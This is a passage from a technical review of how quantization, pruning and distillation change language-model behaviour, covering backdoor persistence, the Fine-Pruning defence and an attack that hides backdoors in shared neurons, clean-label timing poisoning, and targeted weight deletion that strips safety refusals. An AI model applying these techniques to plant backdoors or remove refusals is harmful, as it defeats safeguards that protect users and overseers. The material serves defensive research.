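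The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to three other options, only one of which is correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. If a model gives two options 0.45 and 0.43, a shift of 0.02 in each can reverse their order, but the same shift would not reverse 0.90 and 0.05. Models have smaller margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 on the questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong.

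One of the 4-bit schemes changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the model had originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became correct, accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. If half did, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, even though 56 answers had switched between right and wrong. The true share is usually above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

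On this account, whether compression changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. Rounding could preserve a rare behaviour that a model carries out with near certainty, but change a common choice between two close options or a decision to refuse a borderline request. Small margins may also explain many of the images that Hooker and colleagues found.

Flips were more common on harder tasks. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits flipped 12–30% of answers on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, compared with 2–4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When Dutta and colleagues pruned a 13-billion-weight model by removing layers from the end, flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy barely changed.

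The changes can be visible to users. When GPT-4 graded conversations on a ten-point scale, the 70-billion-weight model scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization. Several smaller models showed no clear drop, and some scored slightly higher, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading.

### Knowledge and reasoning

The broadest comparison of capabilities is UniComp, in which von Rad and colleagues tested their seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and they scored each compressed model by the share of the original's accuracy it retained. They concluded that compression largely preserves factual knowledge but does more damage to multi-step reasoning, performance in other languages and the ability to follow instructions. (Safety did not track capability.)

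The results for Llama-3.1-8B are in per cent and include two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. The "languages" column gives scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Languages | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 56.0 | 28.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 54.2 | 28.3 |
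| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 49.3 | 25.3 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 40.6 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 40.7 | 20.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 48.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 46.3 | 25.0 |
| Narrower layers, then distillation | 58.0 | 51.6 | 12.4 | 42.5 | 12.7 |
| Half the layers, then distillation | 60.9 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 42.8 | 14.0 |

Quantization left the MMLU score intact but cut the MATH-500 score by about a third. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If a solution had 20 independent steps and compression lowered the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 95%, the chance of a correct solution would fall from 82% to 36%. The chance of correctly answering a multiple-choice question that took only one such step would fall by just four percentage points.

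Part of the gap between knowledge and reasoning comes from guessing, however. Someone who knows nothing scores about 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K, so a ratio of raw scores flatters the compressed model on MMLU. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate $g$ from both accuracies:

$$\text{retention above guessing} = \frac{a_{\text{compressed}} - g}{a_{\text{original}} - g}.$$

For Wanda on MMLU, this correction lowers the share retained from 66% to 43% (15.6 / 36.4). Correcting all five tests in the knowledge score lowers Wanda's average from 84% to about 72%. One of the three reasoning tests, GPQA-Diamond, is also multiple choice. Wanda's score of 23.3% on it is no better than guessing but counts as 70% retained, which raises its reasoning average to 40%. On the two maths tests alone, Wanda retains 25%. Reasoning still suffers more than knowledge after these corrections, but pruning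 damages knowledge much more than the uncorrected average suggests.

The other two findings depend more on the model and method. Qwen-2.5-7B pruned with Wanda kept 93% of its multilingual score, slightly more than the 90% it kept of its knowledge score. The instruction-following score comes from only 300 prompts, and for Llama pruned with Wanda, the 95% confidence interval for the share retained is 52% to 94%. The distilled Llama models clearly lost instruction-following ability, but the evidence that pruning damages it more than knowledge is weak.

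### Why facts can also fail first

An earlier study, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Jin, Clement and colleagues pruned six models of up to 33 billion weights and compared the models' recall of facts stored in the weights with their use of information supplied in the prompt. For each ability, they measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% relative to the original model.

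The pruning limit was 30–40% of the weights for trivia questions without supporting text and 50–60% when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. It was 70% when the task was to follow a passage whose made-up answer contradicted what the model had learned. In this last test, one model's accuracy rose by 9.7% after pruning, perhaps because its memory of the true answer had weakened and interfered less.

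The models also had to learn new rules from the prompt. Jin and colleagues showed them 32 examples, each with four random numbers and a label, and asked for the label of a new set of numbers. The models could still do this with 60–70% of their weights removed. Making the task harder by adding more numbers to each example didn't change the result.

Differences in testing explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. The pruning algorithms can't explain it, because both studies used Wanda and SparseGPT. Jin and colleagues required the model to produce the answer and counted only exact matches. Von Rad and colleagues gave the model the options and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. A model with a weakened memory of a name may still recognise it among the options even if it can't produce it.

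The tasks that pruned models could still do, copying an answer from a passage and assigning a label, also require only short outputs. A GSM8K solution requires many tokens, and one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore tested *in-context learning*, the use of information in the prompt, and we can infer little about long reasoning from their results.

Sparsity also matters, because Von Rad and colleagues pruned half of the weights, more than the limit Jin and colleagues found for facts. At that level, SparseGPT lowered Llama's MMLU score by 21% and Wanda by 34%, so knowledge would have failed the 5% test too. The two studies are compatible if pruning weakens stored facts early, leaves short uses of the prompt mostly intact, and destroys long solutions by the time half the weights are gone.

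Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store independent facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while one small mechanism can serve many kinds of in-context learning. They found the same pattern without pruning. Replacing a 30-billion-weight OPT model with a 13-billion-weight one, trained on the same amount of text, lowered accuracy on facts by more than 5%. When the prompt contained the answer, a 6.7-billion-weight model was good enough.

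*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) describes a cleaner test of this idea, in which GPT-2 models were trained separately on random number sequences and on sequences generated by simple formulas. Under more aggressive quantization, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far faster than the formula-generated ones. A random sequence has no shorter description, so a model has to store all of it. Compression here seems to remove what takes the most information to store, even though recalling a stored number probably takes no more computation than working out the next term of a formula.

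Newer reasoning models show a similar pattern. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) reports that in quantized, pruned and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the number of weights affects memorised knowledge more than reasoning. This makes pruning and distillation riskier for knowledge than quantization, which keeps every weight. It would also explain why trivia answers rarely flipped when Dutta and colleagues quantized large models, but trivia failed first when Jin and colleagues pruned theirs.

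### Calibrating on reasoning

The usual calibration text from the web contains few worked maths solutions. Von Rad and colleagues replaced it with training examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-c, a set of school science questions, and pruned half of Llama's weights with SparseGPT, as before. The change in calibration text raised the pruned model's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.9% to 55.0%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.2% to 59.0%.

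Changing the calibration text recovered about 45% of what Llama had lost on GSM8K, with the same number of weights removed and the same arithmetic per token. That part of the loss therefore occurred because the original text rarely used some weights that mattered for maths, so the pruning method removed them, and not because reasoning takes a lot of computation. Some of the improvement may be specific to these benchmarks, since the calibration examples came from the same sources as the test questions, but Llama's MMLU score also rose from 48.3% to 56.9%.

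With quantization, by contrast, reasoning examples did not significantly improve reasoning, and on Qwen they lowered AWQ's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 79.6% to 54.7%. Some of quantization's damage to reasoning may instead come from errors in particular parts of the network. According to *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, current methods round the final layer and some neuron weights too coarsely, and protecting 2% of all weights raised average accuracy by 6.57%.

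### Rare or costly

Languages provide a rough test of rarity, because models see much less text in some than in others. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss on low-resource languages, the ones with less text available. Their ratios again include correct guesses, though, and models start closer to the guessing rate in these languages. With guesses subtracted, Llama's results differ by method:

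| Method | High-resource languages retained | Low-resource languages retained |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 57% | 30% |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 71% | 55% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93% | 98% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 77% | 83% |

Pruning appears to do more damage to languages that were less common in Llama's training data, while quantization does not. Rarity is only one possible reason, because Llama was also worse at these languages before compression, which probably made its margins smaller, and the calibration text was English.

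There is less evidence about how much computation the damaged behaviours use. Hooker, Jin, Dutta and their colleagues compared accuracy or answers and did not measure the computation behind any behaviour. Von Rad and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but only for one pass through the whole model, and that count is the same for a trivia question and a maths problem of equal length. A maths solution takes more computation in total because the model generates more tokens, but it also differs from a multiple-choice question in its format, the chance of guessing correctly and how well the calibration text covers it.

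The two distilled Llama models come closest to isolating the effect of serial computation, since they do almost the same amount of arithmetic and went through the same distillation procedure, but one has half as many layers. The 16-layer model scored 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 51.6% for the 32-layer model, but it scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 60.9% to 58.0%. Halving the sequential steps per token thus seems to damage multi-step reasoning in particular. A penalty on serial computation should have this effect, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

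Von Rad and colleagues tried to confirm that depth was responsible by pruning weights in only the first or only the second half of the layers. Reasoning collapsed in both cases. But removing scattered weights leaves the number of layers unchanged, so this experiment doesn't test depth. Its results are also hard to reconcile with the others. The model retained only 10–11% of its reasoning score with under 10% of all weights removed, but 40–48% with half of all weights removed.

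Even if removing layers damages long chains of computation first, a short chain of deceptive reasoning might survive. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer needs ten extra serial steps, far fewer than a model takes to write out a school maths solution.

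## Pruning backdoors and pruning refusals

Arithmetic and trivia are hard to locate in a network because a model learns them gradually from a huge amount of text. Backdoors and refusals usually come from shorter, separate stages of training, and experimenters can check for each with a fixed set of prompts. Developers want to remove backdoors and keep refusals, but the experiments suggest that pruning tends to remove either one when it depends on weights that aren't needed for the network's other behaviour.

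### Neurons that stay idle on clean inputs

The idea of pruning away a backdoor comes from work on image and speech classifiers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*Fine-Pruning*, 2018) considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network and receives one with a backdoor. The user has clean test inputs but doesn't know the trigger. Earlier experiments had found that triggered inputs activate neurons that are otherwise dormant, which suggests that the backdoor uses spare capacity. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the user could therefore find these neurons without the trigger, by looking for ones that stay inactive on the clean inputs.

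"Fine-Pruning" reproduced three backdoor attacks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network classified each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them.

The defence runs the network on clean inputs, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons starting with the least active. Deleting the first neurons changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. The defence then deleted neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate dropped sharply once 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. After that, it began to delete neurons that the network needed for clean inputs. When Liu and colleagues stopped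 pruning at a 4% loss of accuracy on clean inputs, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Ordinary pruning can have the same effect. If a neuron is always zero on the calibration data, its outgoing weights have a Wanda score of zero, so Wanda removes them first. The ideal compressor described earlier would also remove such a neuron, however small the penalty for keeping it. But neurons in current language models rarely output exactly zero, and a backdoor doesn't have to use idle neurons.

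### Moving a backdoor onto working neurons

Liu and colleagues showed this by designing an attack against their own defence. The attacker first trains a clean network and deletes its idle neurons, then trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, lowering their biases to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes idle neurons removes only these decoys and leaves the backdoor in place.

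In the face network, this backdoor kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. In the speech network, pruning enough to cut the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. The trigger and the behaviour it caused were the same in both attacks, but this backdoor used neurons that the network also needed for clean inputs. Two behaviours can share a neuron if, for example, one depends on whether the neuron is active and the other on how strongly it is active.

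Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. It changes neurons that clean inputs activate but hardly changes idle ones, which have no effect on the loss. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For traffic signs, the rate is the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

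| Network and attack | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original attack | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8 | ineffective | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, original attack | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78 | ineffective | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9 | ineffective | 41.9 | 36.6 |

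The combination did at least as well as either step alone and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But much of its success against backdoors that share neurons with clean inputs comes from retraining, which isn't compression. Liu and colleagues also didn't guarantee that it would stop a better attack. An attacker might find backdoored weights that already suit clean inputs, so that fine-tuning would barely change them.

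### Backdoors in language models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning removes backdoors from language models. They fine-tuned backdoors into six models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B, using triggers such as the word "pls". One type of backdoor suppressed refusals, so the model answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. Another made its answers to ordinary questions extremely negative in tone.

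They expected pruning to damage backdoors before general abilities. A model learns its general abilities from varied data and probably stores them redundantly, whereas narrow fine-tuning might create a small, localised circuit. To test this, they compared five pruning strategies: deleting attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. They applied each strategy at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity and measured general ability with MMLU.

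The results at 50% sparsity are averages over models and triggers. The last column uses the correction for guessing introduced earlier and assumes an original score of 58% throughout.

| Backdoor and pruning | Attack success rate | Success retained | MMLU after pruning | MMLU retained above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, attention heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 43–45% | 55–61% |
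| Refusal suppression, MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 43–45% | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression, scattered weights | 21% → 2% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Negative sentiment, heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 57% | 44% | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis holds for refusal suppression under structured pruning, because the models kept about 75% of their raw MMLU score while the backdoor's success rate fell by half to two thirds. After the correction, only MLP pruning clearly reduced the backdoor more than general ability. Deleting attention heads reduced the backdoor only slightly more, and deleting scattered weights nearly destroyed both.

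Hughes and colleagues also found that the sentiment backdoor declined in step with general ability. They concluded that it is at least as widely distributed across the model as the abilities that MMLU measures. Tone affects every sentence a model writes, so a backdoor that changes tone may have to act through many of the parts that produce text, although the experiment didn't trace this.

Many of the refusal backdoors also barely worked to begin with, although the strongest one in each model succeeded on 22–82% of triggered prompts. Even without the trigger, the models with those strongest backdoors complied with 0–45% of harmful requests, averaging about 16%, so some of the 21% starting rate may be compliance unrelated to the trigger.

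### What counts as success in a broken model

At 90% sparsity, MMLU accuracy fell to 24%, no better than guessing, but the success rate of the sentiment backdoor rose to 61–81%. Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoor as persisting and in some cases amplifying. But a model that could no longer answer questions seems unlikely to have become better at recognising a trigger and responding with the right tone.

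The grading method suggests a simpler explanation. Another language model judged whether each answer was dramatically pessimistic, as opposed to calm, neutral or professional. Garbled text is hardly calm or professional, so the judge may have classified some of it as negative. To find out, one could give the same pruned model prompts without the trigger and calculate

$$\text{trigger effect} = \text{success with trigger} - \text{success without trigger}.$$

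Before pruning, models with the strongest sentiment backdoors gave negative answers to only 1–3% of untriggered prompts. If a pruned model gave negative answers to 70% of prompts both with and without the trigger, the trigger would have no effect, so the backdoor would be gone. The published pruning figures are raw success rates, so we can't tell from them whether this happened or the backdoor still works.

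For refusal suppression, the error could go in the other direction. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it contained the harmful behaviour the prompt requested, so a model that tried to comply but could no longer write coherent instructions would score zero. This probably explains some of the fall to 2% under scattered pruning. It may also affect the structured results, since von Rad and colleagues found that long solutions fail before multiple-choice answers. A fairer comparison would test whether the pruned model can write harmless instructions of similar length and difficulty.

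### Triggers that use ordinary processing

The sunglasses and the Post-it note are distinctive objects that a few spare neurons could detect. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) studied triggers that are harder to isolate. It used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One trigger was a sentence structure that begins with a subordinate clause, and the other was a biblical or poetic style. Either trigger made the model classify negative reviews as positive.

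They compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to delete. Some ranked heads by the size of the loss gradient, by variance or by uncertainty, while others used reinforcement learning or random selection. They fine-tuned the models on clean reviews and measured the share of negative reviews that the models classified as positive.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
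| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Six pruning strategies, range | 31.7–37.5% | 28.1–33.0% |

Compared with standard fine-tuning, the best pruning strategies reduced the flips by 10 and 7 percentage points. But raising the learning rate worked almost as well without removing any heads. The remaining differences of 1.7 and 0.1 points are smaller than the variation of nearly 4 points reported for the higher learning rate. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout, so the task didn't need the pruned heads, but few of them seem to have been essential to the backdoors. A model probably uses some of the same heads to recognise a subordinate clause whether or not the clause is a trigger.

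The effect is clearer in *spiking* neural networks, whose neurons send pulses over time and can therefore respond to when an input arrives. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing only the timing of events in some training recordings, for example by compressing all of a recording's events into a short burst. They altered only recordings that already belonged to the target class and left the labels correct, so this is a *clean-label* attack. In the strongest cases, the network assigned every triggered recording from another class to the target class.

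They then pruned the least active neurons in the layer before the output until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4 points. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, the attack success rate didn't change in three and fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others. Those reductions varied so much between training runs that Riaño and colleagues did not consider them a consistent benefit. They attribute the failure to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already used for clean samples.

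This resembles the attack that Liu and colleagues designed, except that here the sharing seems to have arisen through ordinary training, without decoys. Riaño and colleagues did not apply the fine-tuning step, but they expected it to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because fine-tuning weakened shared backdoors in all three of their networks. This effect remains untested in spiking networks.

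### The weights that refusals depend on

If a behaviour's location matters more than whether anyone wants it, pruning should also be able to remove refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for much else. They scored each weight on a dataset $D$ by

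$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\,W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss on an example would change if the weight were zero. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents increases on some examples from cancelling decreases on others.

They calculated the scores once on harmful requests paired with refusals, and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then deleted the weights in the top $q$ per cent for safety that were not in the top $p$ per cent for general usefulness:

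$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p).$$

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 weights and both percentages are 5. Each list then contains 50 weights. If 20 appear on both lists, the method deletes the other 30 safety weights, or 3% of the matrix.

Deleting less than 3% of the weights in this way made the 7-billion-weight model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. A variant removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights, and in one case compliance rose from zero to 71% while accuracy remained at 58%.

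Excluding the useful weights from deletion is essential. When Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring safety weights without this step, refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. Guessing would give about 37.5%, since three of the six tasks have two options and the other three usually have four. The grading is also misleading for such a damaged model, because it counted any answer, even nonsense, as compliance if it lacked a typical refusal phrase.

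Some weights are thus important for refusals but less important for the ordinary tasks. Ordinary pruning might still keep them. The best settings for $p$ and $q$ were around 5%, so a weight that just misses the top 5% for usefulness could still be in the top 10% and survive the removal of half the network. Wei and colleagues found the weights only because they had examples of refusals to score.

They also tried less targeted pruning. Deleting 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50% and noticeably weakened refusals. Deleting the weights with the *lowest* safety scores kept accuracy above 50% and slightly improved resistance to attacks that manipulate how the model picks its tokens. This agrees with the earlier results on mathematics, where pruning did less damage if the calibration data contained worked solutions.

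However, protecting the refusal weights isn't enough to preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights, up to 48% of the total, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 50 ordinary instructions. The model then complied with 91% of harmful requests, the same rate as when no weights were frozen. Fine-tuning may have created a way to bypass the original mechanism, so a small set of weights can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it.

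### Harmful answers are separable too

In the same kind of model, the ability to write harmful answers also depends on a small set of weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used examples of harmful answers to find these weights, then deleted about 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, even with refusals disabled. They kept most of their other abilities. Instruction-following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused more harmless requests.

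Not every ability can be isolated like this. Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge and could not remove it separately. They also found that harmful answers were easier to separate in models with refusal training than in those without it. In successive versions of one OLMo model, the separation grew gradually as alignment training progressed. The later versions had also had more training in general, so it is hard to attribute this growth to refusal training alone. Still, separability evidently depends on a model's training history as well as on the behaviour.

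One model can therefore contain separable sets of weights for refusing and for producing the answers it should refuse. A method that removed all separable weights could damage both abilities. Orgad and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that pruning had disrupted the model's ability to produce them but left the underlying knowledge in place.

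### When pruning strengthens refusals

Light pruning can even increase refusals. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) pruned the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight models with Wanda and tested the models with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training. They combined 225 harmful tasks with 10 jailbreak templates, such as instructions to play an unscrupulous character.

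Llama 2 chat's refusal rate rose as sparsity increased to 20%, by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30% sparsity, however, the model was less resistant than the unpruned original. Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, which refused least often before pruning, hardly changed, so pruning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse rather than created one.

This result is more convincing than many others because Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or incorrect attempts as successful jailbreaks, so garbled answers would have made the pruned models look less safe. Llama also kept most of its general abilities at 20% sparsity, with MMLU falling from 48.3% to 47.5% and GSM8K from 19.7% to 18.2%.

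Their other tests add little evidence. When they put requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful tasks, into the same templates, the original Llama model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the pruned versions refused between 5,695 and 5,706. An automated attack on ten requests succeeded four times against the original model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. Hasan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives 0.09.

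They suggest that a pruned model attends less to the jailbreak's pretext and more to the harmful task. They measured the share of attention from words in the harmful task that went to other words in that task rather than to the surrounding story. Both this share and the refusal rate peaked at 20% sparsity. If they are right, light pruning damages the model's response to an elaborate pretext before it damages refusal, and heavier pruning damages both. But a match across a few sparsity levels in one model is weak evidence for this mechanism.

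Pruning only the attention layers gave better resistance than pruning the MLP layers or the whole model. This fits another finding by Wei and colleagues, that the most important weights for safety and for general usefulness overlap more in attention layers than in MLP layers. Pruning that protects useful weights would therefore protect more of the safety weights in attention layers.

### When pruning weakens refusals

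More recent experiments with heavier or structured pruning found that it weakened refusals. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from several families of small language models, and refusal of unsafe prompts fell in every family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. Retraining sometimes reversed the loss. Before pruning, a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning, brief retraining on data that included safety examples restored both tendencies, while retraining without those examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

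These results are compatible with those of Hasan and colleagues, who removed up to 20% of the weights in the attention layers but kept every layer, and found that their models refused more jailbreaks. Deleting a whole layer removes every weight in it that refusals depend on, including those the model also uses for other things. The retraining data also matter, since the same pruned model can recover its refusals or lose most of its unnecessary ones depending on the examples used.

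Another approach protects the relevant parts during pruning. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that detects harmful prompts and doesn't prune the structures that matter for refusing them. With the same amount of computation, its refusal rates were up to 50% higher than those of the pruning method it builds on, so the difference came from which parts it removed.

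### Separable behaviours and removal

In most of these experiments, researchers infer separability from the result of pruning. Hughes and colleagues, for example, observed that MLP pruning damaged refusal suppression faster than it lowered MMLU scores, and concluded that the backdoor occupies a sparser circuit. Separability inferred this way describes the result but doesn't predict it. A better test is to change how separable a behaviour is and then prune the network.

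Liu and colleagues made their backdoors survive pruning by moving them onto shared neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) did something similar with refusals. During fine-tuning, it gradually removed the neurons most critical to safety and trained the model to refuse with the remaining ones. The resulting models were much more robust to attacks that delete safety neurons, and the success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%. Together, these results are good evidence that location affects whether a behaviour survives, desirable or not.

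Ordinary pruning removes a behavior only if the weights behind it are separable, score low on the calibration data, and have a function that no other part of the network can take over. The backdoors in Liu and colleagues' original attacks met all three conditions. The refusal weights that Wei and colleagues isolated are separable, but they could score high enough on ordinary text to survive.

None of these criteria measures how much computation a behaviour requires. Recognising a pair of sunglasses takes little computation, yet pruning completely removed the backdoor they triggered, because its neurons were idle on clean inputs. A long chain of deceptive reasoning that used the same neurons as ordinary reasoning would be much harder to prune away. Repeated pruning might even make the problem worse if the retraining data still rewarded the deception, because training could rebuild the behaviour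 on the surviving neurons, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko rebuilt refusals.

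## Backdoors in quantized models

Pruning works against backdoors whose neurons stay idle on clean inputs, because it deletes those neurons. Quantization keeps them, and plain rounding applies the same rule to every weight, including those behind a backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends on whether rounding moves the weights far enough to change the network's answer on inputs containing the trigger.

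### The smallest change that alters an answer

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) calculates the smallest change to a network's weights that changes its answer. The size of this change depends on the margin $\gamma$, the difference between the raw scores, not the probabilities, of the network's first and second choices.

Suppose the last layer of a traffic-sign network has two inputs and outputs one score for "speed limit" and one for "stop". The network has a backdoor that makes it classify a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed limit. For this sign, the last layer's inputs are 3 and 4. The layer's weights are invented, and 4-bit quantization rounds them to multiples of 0.1.

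| Class | Weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.33, 0.68 | 3.71 | 0.3, 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stop | −0.80, 0.24 | −1.44 | −0.8, 0.2 | −1.6 |

The margin is 5.15. The smallest weight change that produces a tie lowers the speed-limit score by 2.575 and raises the stop score by the same amount. It adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, by 0.309 for the input of 3 and 0.412 for the input of 4. The size of this change, the square root of the sum of the four squared adjustments, is 0.73. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05, so its total change, measured the same way, is at most 0.1 and can't remove this backdoor. In this case, rounding changed the weights by 0.054 and increased the margin to 5.3.

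More generally, if a layer receives the inputs $\mathbf{z}$ and its output has to change by $\mathbf{d}$, the smallest sufficient change to its weights is

$$\Delta \mathbf{W}^* = \frac{\mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{z}^\top}{\|\mathbf{z}\|_2^2}.$$

In the last layer, $\mathbf{d}$ moves two scores by $\gamma/2$ each, so the change has size $\gamma / (\sqrt{2}\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_2)$. For an earlier layer, the formula also requires the later layers to be invertible near the current output. Evans and Tanner tested the formula by training single layers of a small five-layer network to flip an answer. Every successful change was larger than the calculated minimum, the closest by about 6%.

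When all layers change at once there is no exact formula, but there is a bound. An answer can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\Delta\theta\|_2,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change to all the weights together and $L$ is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. If the margin is larger than the right-hand side, the answer provably stays the same. If it is smaller, the answer may or may not change. Neither formula has a term for how rare an input is or how much computation the behaviour takes.

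This guarantee is too weak to explain why backdoors survive in full-sized networks. For one image in ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, Evans and Tanner measured a margin of 2.55 and estimated $L$ at about 564. The guarantee therefore covers changes of up to 0.0032. If rounding moved every weight by 0.0001, the total change would be 0.33, about a hundred times that limit.

But the bound assumes that every weight moves in the most damaging direction. Rounding errors are closer to random, so some raise the margin and others lower it. If the errors of 0.0001 had independent signs, they would typically shift the margin by no more than about 0.08, which is small compared with 2.55. So a backdoor with a large margin can survive rounding errors much larger than the bound guarantees.

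### Image classifiers after rounding

Evans and Tanner also trained image classifiers with ordinary backdoors, as controls for another experiment. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. They used four architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Attack success, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Clean accuracy, 32 → 4 bits |
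|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 94.9 | 94.8 | 78.5 | 82.7 → 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 → 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 93.3 → 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 85.6 → 83.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 98.1 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 39.8 → 34.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 40.1 → 12.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 56.8 → 53.1 |
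| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 41.3 → 38.7 |

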